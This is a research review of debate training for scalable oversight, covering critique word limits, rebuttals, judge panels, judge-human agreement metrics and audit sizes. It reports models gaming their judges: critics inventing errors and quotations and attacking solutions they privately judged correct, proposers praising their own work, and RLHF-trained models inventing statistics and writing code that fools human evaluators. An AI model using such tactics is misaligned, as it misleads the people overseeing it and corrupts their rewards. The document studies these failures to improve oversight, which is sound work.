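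Private reasoning lets a critic test its objections before it makes them. For *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' reasoning to save money. Without it, critics often raised several supposed flaws, realised that they were not flaws, and only then found a real one, by which point the judge had good reason to distrust them.

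Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback, because a critic can privately conclude that a solution is correct and attack it anyway. Showing the judge this reasoning might expose such critics at first. But the reasoning would then affect the reward, so training would favour reasoning that looks convincing to the judge, though neither project tested this.

Kenton and colleagues also gave the judge detailed instructions to ignore persuasive language and to treat the critique with suspicion, since the critic might attack a correct solution. The judge was also told to fail any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, in case the proposer had made the result up. These instructions required almost no extra resources but gave limited protection. The single player still won by praising its own solutions, and a weakened judge still believed critics who invented quotations.

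### Telling the debaters to be honest

The researchers tried two prompts for the critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. The other prompt asked it for the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no mistake, this prompt told it to point the judge to the part most worth checking, without suggesting that the solution was right.

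Training produced the same quibbling critics under both prompts, because a critic that confirms a solution gives up its reward.

Training also taught a proposer to ignore a prompt telling it to give a wrong answer, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. But a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge kept believing them, so the critic was not penalized. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

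### Limiting the length of critiques

Debate training worked in this project only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. Before that, the critic won almost every debate by writing long ones.

The prompt set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and a critique that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. This penalty discourages long critiques without ruling them out. For example, if the penalty were 0.002 per extra word, a critique 100 words over the limit would lose 0.2. With eight votes per debate, each worth 0.125, the extra words would have to win at least two more votes to offset that loss. The limit also applied to rebuttals, but not to the proposer's solution or the debaters' private reasoning.

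Runs at each of the three limits had similar peak accuracy, so the exact limit doesn't seem to matter much within that range. At 150 words, however, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. The paper reports no runs with limits above 150 words, so we don't know how high the limit could go before exploitation returned.

A short critique can expose a serious error. One problem in the published transcripts reduces to finding the smallest possible value of *E* × *F*, where *E* is the sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1, *F* is the sum of their reciprocals, and *E* + *F* = 8. The proposer assumed that *E* could be as low as about 3.62 and answered 15.86. In about 75 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers meet these conditions at that value of *E*, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one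 real solution. The judge ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, which is so close to the proposer's answer that a rough estimate would not have revealed the mistake.

With critiques limited to 150 words, a critic that needs 300 to show why a subtle step fails has to leave out part of its argument, and the judge may then pass a wrong answer. In their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers acknowledge that the limit may block some substantive critiques. This would probably matter more outside competition mathematics, because a large program or a research report is hard to criticise in 150 words.

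### Adding a rebuttal

A rebuttal lets the proposer answer false accusations. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the weakened judge, which could write fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were most stable when it read a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, less stable without the rebuttal, and least stable with the solution alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a proposer almost as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge without a rebuttal.

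The standard judge gained nothing from the extra round in preliminary runs, probably because its verdicts were already holding up.

With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but fell at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the starting level. That makes sense if the initial errors are mostly random, because debaters can't exploit random errors.

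The researchers had hoped for better rebuttals. The proposer copied the critic's use of bold text and capital letters and made accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

Evidence on rebuttals from untrained models is mixed. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals made no measurable difference, even in the two pairs where the critic had failed to help the judge. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, so they had little to add in further speeches. An extra round may therefore help a weak judge only if the debaters know something that the judge doesn't.

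The extra round also reduces how much training goes to the solutions. For each training example, Kenton and colleagues picked one speech at random, generated several versions of it, and played each version through to a verdict. The model learned only from the differences between those versions. Going from two speeches to three therefore cuts the share of examples that train the proposer's solution from half to a third. Since the team plans to keep only the first answer at deployment, the other two-thirds of the training would go to speeches it won't use.

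### Using a more capable judge

In the Qwen runs, exploitation came later and was milder with the stronger judge. But that judge was nearly perfect at the start, which left the critic fewer mistakes to exploit.

Kenton and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they used the same judge model with and without its reasoning. With a critique but no rebuttal, the judge's verdicts were much less stable without reasoning than with it. Both comparisons suggest that a better judge delays exploitation, but neither shows that a better judge prevents it.

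Better judging can cost more than the critique. Early in the single-player runs, the standard judge wrote about 3,000 words per verdict, or about 24,000 for eight votes, compared with fewer than 400 in total for eight votes from the weakened judge. A developer could save money by taking fewer votes, but the rewards would be noisier.

Arcadia Alignment found that, on programming problems, letting its judge reason before deciding helped mainly when the judge assessed a solution alone and made little difference when there was a critic. A critic may therefore partly replace longer reasoning by the judge, at least before training teaches the critic to exploit the judge.

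### Formats that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without a critic. In one experiment, the judge compared two solutions and gave 1 to the one it thought better and 0 to the other. They hoped that a correct solution would make the errors in an incorrect one easier to see, but the proposer exploited the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

The format forces the judge to choose a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two in a pair are independent, 58% of pairs are like this. The share is higher when both solutions answer the same question, since they tend to succeed or fail together. Correctness can't decide the winner in these pairs, so the reward depends on something else, such as style.

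Another experiment required the proposer to write its solution in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary single-player runs and eventually fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics.

This result suggests that rules about presentation can have serious drawbacks when they apply to the solution. The word limit avoided this problem because it applied only to critiques and rebuttals. The result doesn't refute the theoretical proposals in which a judge checks one disputed step, because there was no critic to choose the step and the judge still had to decide whether the final answer was correct.

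Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than the single player, and possibly did worse. The paper doesn't explain why. Draws may remove useful differences between rewards, since eight draws on a hard question would leave the debaters with nothing to learn from.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

A frozen critic would make debate training more efficient, because every example could train the proposer. Kenton and colleagues tried existing models as frozen critics in preliminary runs, but these runs did about as well as the single player or worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

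Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from improving the critic, but it used selection instead of training. Its method, best-of-*n*, draws *n* responses and keeps the one the judge scores best. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A smaller open model then scored the debates.

With these scores, the researchers could calculate the effect of different amounts of selection without generating new debates. If a pool contains *N* solutions ranked from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), the chance that best-of-*n* selects the solution with rank *r* is

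(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* draws ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that they all rank below *r*. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of selection when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. For critics the ranking is reversed, so selection favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most.

On programming problems, solutions selected by the judge's score alone won more often but were less accurate, so selection can reproduce judge exploitation. Adding a prompted critic prevented the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most effective of ten critiques added almost nothing on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs.

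This average hides differences between questions. Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly because the selected critiques were better at finding a numerical counterexample. One of these problems was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from its centre. The proposed program used a simple formula that matched the sample answer but was wrong in general. After a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 0.59 chance of being right. A stronger critique tested the formula on a star with two arms of length one and claimed that the answer should be 4, not 6. The judge's score then fell to 0.

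The program and the critique's arithmetic were both wrong. Reaching the first tip takes one step, and returning to the centre takes another. Reaching the other tip then takes three more steps on average, so the correct answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict after reading a false calculation. Selection by the judge's score rewards a calculation like this as much as a correct one.

The two projects' findings may both be correct. Selection can choose only among responses the model already produces, whereas training can make a rare trick common and spread it to other questions. A frozen critic might handle all 50 solutions in the pool and still fail after a few hundred updates, once the proposer has learned what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also describes its result as inconclusive. Stronger selection makes the estimates noisier by concentrating them on fewer critiques, so the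 method could miss a small benefit.

The evidence that training is essential isn't strong either. It comes from preliminary runs, and the paper doesn't report how their prompts and other settings compared with those of the main experiment.

A controlled training experiment could settle whether the critic needs training. The runs would use the same proposer, judge, word limit and problems, give the proposer the same amount of training, and differ only in whether the critic was absent, frozen or trained. The problems would have to be hard enough, and the runs long enough, for the proposer to start exploiting the judge despite the frozen critic, because until then a trained critic may have nothing to add. If accuracy then fell with the frozen critic but held with the trained one, the critic would need training. If it held with both, developers could save the cost of training the critic.

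A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post suggests another way to use a frozen critic. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques of the same solution helped considerably. Selecting the most damaging critique added little more, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Generating and judging the extra critiques takes more compute, but averaging them doesn't require training a critic.

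Selection experiments can be expensive. Arcadia Alignment paid about $500 per question for the debaters and $3 for the judge. That is twice the compute cost of the modest training run priced earlier, although Arcadia's debaters were a much more capable commercial model. Rebuttals accounted for about 95% of the model calls, so a version without them would be far cheaper.

### When a critic knows the answer but can't persuade the judge

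In the main debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward levelled off early, and the critic stopped improving against a fixed proposer after about a quarter of the run. The researchers then froze the proposer and trained the critic alone, using the answer key, to find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability.

The critic learned to classify solutions well in one version of the test described earlier, but it improved only slowly in the other version, where it had to get the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict.

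A simple model shows how a stubborn judge could cause this. Suppose the judge adopts the critic's verdict with probability *s* and otherwise keeps its own, which is correct with probability *j*. Then

chance of a correct verdict if the critic is right = *s* + (1 − *s*)*j*

chance of a correct verdict if the critic is wrong = (1 − *s*)*j*

On average, the critic earns *s* more for being right than for being wrong. If the judge follows the critic one time in five, *s* is only 0.2, and the critic would need roughly 25 times as many debates to get as clear a signal as it would from a judge who always followed it. If that judge is right 70% of the time by itself, even a perfect critic would raise its accuracy only to 76%.

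In that situation the judge is the bottleneck, and training the critic further would achieve little. But a judge who always agreed with the critic would be worse, because a critic trained to win would condemn every solution. A useful judge must accept sound objections and reject unsound ones. The successful pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* came close to this, since their judges checked the critic's claims and were about as accurate as the critic.

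The test doesn't prove that stubbornness was the cause, because the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from. The critic also had a harder task than in ordinary debate, since it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The researchers warn that rewards in the two versions aren't directly comparable. Repeating the second version with a more capable judge would show whether the critic learns faster when the judge can follow its arguments.

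### Changing the payoffs

A developer could also try to design a game in which dishonest tactics give no advantage. In theory, prover-estimator debate does this by having an estimator give a probability for each part of the prover's argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game on reading questions.

The prover earned rewards for reaching correct answers and for finding parts of its argument where the estimator's probability was badly wrong. The estimator learned to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and 1 for a true claim or 0 for a false one. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. Larger commercial models checked the claims at the end of each debate.

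The models learned very little. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover remained almost identical to its starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Its arguments often broke down into parts that had little to do with the original claim.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game with good incentives in theory may not be learnable in practice, and they describe the problem as structural, not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because their prover hardly changed in training and the experiment therefore can't show where its incentives would lead. They list small models, short debates and weak supervision of the prover's arguments as likely reasons for the lack of learning. A larger test would take a lot of compute. Their 8-billion-parameter run used 200 gigabytes of GPU memory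 and took four days for 120 iterations.

### The cost of training two debaters

Debate training is also slower than training a single player. Kenton and colleagues' debate runs needed more steps to reach their peak accuracy. These runs used a quarter of the single player's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and only half of each batch trained the solutions.

If progress were proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch, the proposer would improve only an eighth as much per step. Real training is less predictable, so this is only a rough guide. If the modest run priced earlier needed eight times as many steps, its compute would rise from $250 to $2,000 and its debates from 51,200 to 409,600. At eight votes per debate, the judge would vote about 3.3 million times. At 11 minutes per verdict, people would need about 75,000 hours to judge each debate just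 once, so slower training makes developers even more dependent on model judges.

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but what it learns as a critic may interfere with what it learns as a proposer. Separate models would avoid this but would need twice the memory. The researchers add that debate makes the software more complex and the training harder to manage.

A slower run may still be worth the money, because debate's accuracy held after its peak.

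### Proposals that still need testing

The researchers who did the Qwen runs suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would give the critic a reason it otherwise lacks to leave correct solutions alone. But in most debates, the judge deciding which critiques are spurious would be the same one the critic is trying to fool.

Suppose attacking a correct solution wins 40% of the time and the judge flags the attack as spurious 20% of the time. If conceding earns nothing, the penalty must exceed 0.4/0.2 = 2 times the reward for a win before conceding becomes the better choice. If the critic learns to win 80% of the time and the judge flags only 5% of its attacks as spurious, the penalty must exceed 16 times the reward. A penalty that large would make honest criticism very risky, because the judge might mistake a sound objection for a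 spurious one. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious. Known answers or human audits could provide more reliable rulings, but only for some debates.

The same team proposes that both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer has the last word. This is practical, since the untrained debaters in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* already spoke simultaneously in each round. It would stop the critic from tailoring its final statement to the proposer's. But the critic could still agree at first and condemn the proposal at the end, as it did in the Qwen runs, because the proposer still could not reply. A rule against new objections in the final statement would address this tactic more directly, as long as the judge enforced it.

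A panel of different judge models might also help, because a trick that fools one model may not fool another. The existing debate runs haven't tested this. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from a single model, which reduces random variation but not any consistent bias. Arcadia Alignment used three judge models, but had each one judge separately and averaged the results afterwards. Guan and Hou took a majority vote over several checks of each final claim, which is closer to a panel, but their debaters learned too little to test it.

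The 2024 run by Arnesen and colleagues gives some reason to expect a panel of judges to help, since some of the trained consultants' tricks seemed to work on only one judge. But the debaters' win rates hardly depended on the judge, so a panel might help less in debate than in single-player training.

The effect would depend on how the panel combines its verdicts. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones. The proposer then learns a trick that gets wrong answers past the first judge 90% of the time but doesn't affect the other two.

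| How the reward is set | Correct answer | Ordinary wrong answer | Wrong answer with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average of three judges | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Majority of three judges | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| All three must pass the answer | 0.51 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

With the first judge alone, the trick earns a higher reward than a correct answer. With any of the three panels, a correct answer would earn more, although the trick would still raise a wrong answer's reward. Requiring all three judges to agree protects best against the proposer, but it helps a dishonest critic, who then has to persuade only one judge to fail a correct answer. A majority vote avoids this weakness because the critic would have to persuade two judges.

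These figures are optimistic, because the same tricks may well work on models trained on similar data. But a developer who already takes eight or nine votes from one judge could form a panel for about the same cost by dividing those votes among three similarly priced models.

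## How closely a model judge must match human verdicts

Irving and colleagues proposed letting a predictor judge most debates. They suggested testing it by showing the same debate to the predictor and to a person and seeing how closely their verdicts match. The test is easy to run, but the results are hard to interpret because a developer has to decide what counts as a match, and a person's verdict may not always be the right one to match. The developer also has to repeat the test as the debaters change.

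### Agreement, calibration and accuracy

Agreement is the share of debates in which the model judge and a person pick the same side. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. If people side with the critic in 90% of debates, a judge that always picks the critic agrees with them 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement, and let *p*ₑ be the agreement we would expect if the two judges picked sides independently at their usual rates. Then

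κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the judge that always picks the critic, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. Correcting for chance matters in debate training because one side may start to win most of the debates. If the model and the person each pick the critic 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of debates by chance alone.

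Calibration is about the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives the proposer a 0.8 chance in each of 100 debates, people should side with the proposer in about 80 of them. This matters most when the judge's confidence is the reward, because an overconfident judge pays too much for a narrow win. A common measure is the Brier score, taken here against human verdicts instead of the truth. Let *pᵢ* be the judge's probability that a person will side with the proposer in debate *i*, and let *hᵢ* be 1 if the person does and 0 if not. Over *n* debates,

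Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *hᵢ*)²

Lower is better, but the score doesn't measure calibration alone. Suppose we group the debates by the probability the judge stated. If group *k* has stated probability *pₖ*, contains a share *wₖ* of the debates, and people side with the proposer in a share *oₖ* of it, then

Brier score = Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² + Σ *wₖoₖ*(1 − *oₖ*)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second measures how mixed the human verdicts are within each group, so it shrinks as the judge gets better at separating the proposer's wins from its losses.

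Accuracy is how often the judge's verdicts match ground truth, regardless of human verdicts. The table shows how much a judge's scores on these properties can differ. It describes four invented judges on debates where each side deserves to win half the time and people pick the right side 70% of the time. The subject expert's mistakes are independent of people's, and the imitator departs from human verdicts at random.

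| Judge | Confidence in its own verdict | Agreement with a person | Kappa | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the person | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 70% |
| Overconfident imitator | 99% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 66% |
| Subject expert | 95% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 95% |
| Coin tosser | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 50% |

The coin tosser is perfectly calibrated but useless. The imitator agrees with people 90% of the time but reports 99% confidence. The expert's confidence exactly matches how often it is correct, but it has the worst Brier score in the table because people agree with it only 68% of the time. A developer who scored the judges only against human verdicts would choose the imitator over the expert.

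Real judges can differ this much in accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people and language models judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

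When there are only two possible verdicts, the rate at which two judges agree can't exceed one minus the difference in their accuracies. On a shared set of debates, judges with the accuracies of GPT-5.2 and these participants could therefore agree at most 67% of the time. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so they weren't a random sample of opinion. But people are likely to start with false beliefs about some of the questions that debate is meant to settle.

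### When people disagree with one another

Disagreement between people limits what the 2018 test can show. Suppose that in every debate, 80% of people would pick one side and 20% the other. Two people would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's side would agree with a single person 80% of the time, the highest rate possible. But if people were unanimous in every debate, a judge that got one in five wrong would also agree with a single person 80% of the time.

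*PromptOps* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to model judges, recommends comparing how often a judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other, wherever the second figure exists. This is sensible, but a judge can match the human figure and still not be good. In the example, a judge with 68% agreement does as well as another person would, yet it sides with the minority in one debate in five.

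A model can also agree with people more than they agree with one another. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) trains models to facilitate group discussions, and 20 people assessed 50 decisions about when and how to intervene. The model judge matched an individual's vote 66% of the time, while two people matched only 47% of the time. The judge matched the majority on 80% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.70. It matched the majority on every decision where people were unanimous or split three to one. The 80% match and the kappa of 0.70 imply chance agreement of about 33%, so the 47% agreement between people was only a little above chance.

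On debates that split people, the judge's probability is more informative than its verdict. If 60% of people would side with the proposer, a well-calibrated judge gives the proposer a probability of 0.6. Models may be too decisive to do this. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compared the spread of models' labels with the spread of people's on questions without a consensus answer, including moral dilemmas and ambiguous sentences. The judges with the most consistent stances matched the human spread least well. Models that compared two answers also took sides more readily than models that rated one answer at a time, which is a concern when a judge has to choose between two debaters.

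### What studies of agreement have found

On many tasks, model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items, each labelled by three people. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and 27 of the models came close enough to count as human-like. Another nine passed a correlation test but not the kappa test. The correlation test is easier to pass because a judge that is always harsher than people can still rank the items in the same order.

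Two smaller studies also looked at language models' behaviour. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether a response broke a particular rule. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three of the researchers used a five-point scale to rate the harmfulness of 150 responses from models in a reinforcement learning experiment. That study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and also accounts for how far apart two ratings are.

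| Study | Measure | Model and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge's Verdict* (GPT-4.5) | Kappa | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Agreement (kappa) | 86.7% (0.71) | 88.9% (0.76) |
| *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* | Alpha | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| *Learning to GUIDE the Group* | Agreement | 66% | 47% |

None of these judges had to decide a debate, and human-level agreement on ordinary grading doesn't establish that a model can judge opposing arguments. *Judge's Verdict* classed gpt-oss-20B as human-like, with a kappa of 0.765. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the same model often summarised a critic's claims without checking them, and it gained almost nothing from having a critic.

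*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) comes closer, since people and models scored the same debate speeches. Some models, including Qwen-72B, agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by average kappa. Strong models, though, gave lower scores than people did. This bias would matter little if a judge marked both debaters down equally, but using a single speech's score as the reward would set a harsher standard than people do. Scoring speeches one at a time is also easier than judging a debate, where the judge has to decide whether a reply answers an objection.

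Model judges need to be compared with people even when they agree with each other. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), several leading models used Grice's maxims, a set of rules for cooperative conversation, to assess debate systems that look up evidence. The models often agreed strongly, partly because some came from the same family. But accuracy estimates based on their consensus didn't reliably match the official scores, and the largest gap was on the maxim of quality, which concerns truthfulness. A developer who replaced human audits with a panel of models could mistake the models' shared errors for correct verdicts.

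### Whether agreement carries over to new cases

A judge can agree closely with people on the examples its developers used to tune it but much less on others. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a model that rated directories of computer code from 1 to 5. After its instructions were tuned on 15 directories, it gave exactly the human score on 80% of them. With the same instructions, agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

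The drop from 80% to 51.9% is weak evidence about agreement with humans, because senior engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories. Another model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, labelled the other 39. The judge matched 12 of the 15 , and 28 of all 54, so it matched about 16 of the model's 39 labels, or 41%. Some of the mismatches may be the labelling model's mistakes.

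The tuning set was also tiny, so 12 matches out of 15 give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%. All the figures come from single runs with one family of models. An exact match on a five-point scale is harder to achieve than agreement on a winner, and the judge's average error on the full set was only 0.57 points.

The result's direction is still plausible. Developers who revise a judge's instructions after reading its mistakes will fix those mistakes first, so they need to test it on debates they haven't used for tuning. The facilitation study may have the same problem, because its researchers refined their instructions after examining where the judge and annotators disagreed.

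Wahi also found it hard to raise agreement by rewriting the instructions. Four revisions left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original 46.3%. It rose to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and even then the judge agreed on only five more directories than with the previous version.

In an early prototype, an automatic optimiser deleted the scoring rules. The judge stopped returning scores, the software filled in a 3 each time, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A constant score carries no information about the code, and its kappa would be 0.

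### Why agreement measured before training misleads

A bigger problem for debate training is that the debaters change. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 97% of ordinary debates but on only 20% of debates that use one particular tactic. If the tactic appears in a share *s* of debates, then

overall agreement = 0.97(1 − *s*) + 0.20*s* = 0.97 − 0.77*s*

At the start of training, the tactic appears in 1% of debates and agreement is 96%. Because the tactic wins, training makes it more common. When it appears in 60% of debates, agreement has fallen to 51%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The first measurement was correct, but it described debates that the trained models no longer produce.

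If each training step multiplies the tactic's odds by 1.2, this change takes about 27 steps. A developer who pooled all the audits from those steps would see agreement of about 83%, because higher agreement in the early debates would raise the average. Developers should therefore measure agreement separately for recent debates.

An agreement rate alone cannot show that a judge is safe to train against, because random disagreement on 20% of debates may do less harm than disagreement on 4% if debaters can learn to cause it.

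*Learning to GUIDE the Group* gives an example of a facilitator model learning from a judge's mistakes. The first version of the judge had a kappa of only 0.29 with people. The facilitator that learned from this judge acquired a rule that it must intervene each time a fixed number of turns had passed, which none of the annotators had endorsed.

Model judges can agree with people more after the model being judged is trained. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared several model judges with people on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. Agreement rose for most judges, and reached 95% for the study's main judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers suggest that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to mark. No judge accepted an answer that people had rejected.

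But these judges were marking answers to factual questions, using a method adapted from a benchmark in which the grader compares each short answer with a known one. That leaves little room for persuasion. A debate judge usually has no known answer and must rely on what the debaters write. None of the debate training runs described earlier reports how agreement with people changed during training, so the size of the drift in practice is unknown.

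### How many debates to audit

Before a developer can fix a tactic, someone has to see it. If a tactic appears in a share *f* of debates, the chance that *n* randomly chosen debates all lack it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*.

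| Share of debates with the tactic | Audits needed | Human time at 11 minutes each | Wages at $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours | $85 |
| 5% | 59 | 11 hours | $173 |
| 1% | 299 | 55 hours | $877 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 549 hours | $8,785 |

The same rule limits what we can conclude from an audit that finds no errors. *Beyond Reasoning* found no false acceptances in 100 answers, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of all answers.

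Audits can include debates with a tactic without anyone noticing the tactic. In the example above, 299 audits at the start of training would include about three debates with the tactic. The judge and the person would disagree on two or three of those, but also on about nine ordinary debates, so someone would have to read the transcripts and spot what the two or three had in common. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least three debates with the tactic needs about 630 audits.

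The formula also applies only if the tactic's share of debates stays constant. The trick in the earlier example spread from one debate in 1,000 to half of all debates in 38 steps. With a 1% audit, or about five debates per step, the chance that at least one audited debate has contained the trick reaches 95% only around step 26, when the trick is already in about 10% of debates. Slow human verdicts could easily take up the 12 steps left before it reaches half, so a developer may need to pause training while people judge.

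Other measurements need their own samples. If the observed agreement is 80%, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 percentage points with 512 audits and 11 points with 50. Calibration takes more verdicts because the developer has to check each level of confidence separately. It takes about 246 human verdicts to check, to within five points, whether people side with the proposer 80% of the time when the judge outputs 0.8. Checking stated probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to the same precision takes about 1,300 in total. One person per debate is enough for calibration because the comparison uses averages over many debates.

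### When the human verdict is wrong

A model judge that perfectly matched human verdicts, the standard so far, would also repeat human errors, and debaters trained against it would learn to cause those errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns to cause human errors when it answers without an opponent.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs for problems with known test cases. The researchers used three rewards meant to stand in for human approval:

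- a predictor trained on the human judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate study
- a predictor trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies
- for programming, whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests.

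| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from Khan and colleagues | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. In the first row, people did worse after training than they would have by tossing a coin.

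The programming result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on agreement with human verdicts. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, only slightly below the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness was 0.49. Although the reward matched human verdicts nearly as well as people matched each other, training on it made people much worse at spotting broken programs.

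An audit might miss a trick that fools both people and the model judge, because the two would keep agreeing while both became less accurate. Only checking verdicts against known answers, or against the judgments of people with more time and better tools, would reveal the problem.

The trained models misled people in ways that a hurried reader would find hard to catch. On the reading task, they invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models answered more accurately and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the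 problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

We can't tell from these results how large the effect would be in debate, because the models were small, the time limits were tight and there was no critic to point out an invented statistic. A good critic should help with this kind of error. But the critic learns from the same flawed verdicts, so it may be rewarded more for misleading people than for correcting them.

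### Correcting for human bias

One reply is that systematic errors are predictable, so developers could build a model of human bias and adjust for it. They would collect human verdicts on questions with known answers, measure when people go wrong, and use the result to reinterpret verdicts on other questions. If a share *a* of answers is correct, and people pass a share *t* of correct answers and *f* of wrong ones, then

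chance that an answer is correct, given that a person passed it = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose half of the answers are correct and people accept 80% of those. With the 41.0% false acceptance rate that Wen and colleagues measured before training on the first reward, an answer that people accept has a 66% chance of being right. With the 65.1% rate they measured afterwards, the chance is 55%. A correction based on the earlier rate would overestimate the chance that an accepted answer is right, so developers would have to keep measuring human errors during training, as well as the judge's.

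This correction makes a pass count for less, but it treats every pass alike. To correct for specific biases, the developer needs to know which features of a debate mislead people. If people trust answers with statistics too much, the judge could give statistics less weight unless it can verify them. This would also penalize honest debaters whose real statistics the judge can't verify. The correction might also fail on questions without known answers, where people may have different biases. And debaters can look for any bias the correction leaves out, as they can with any fixed model judge.

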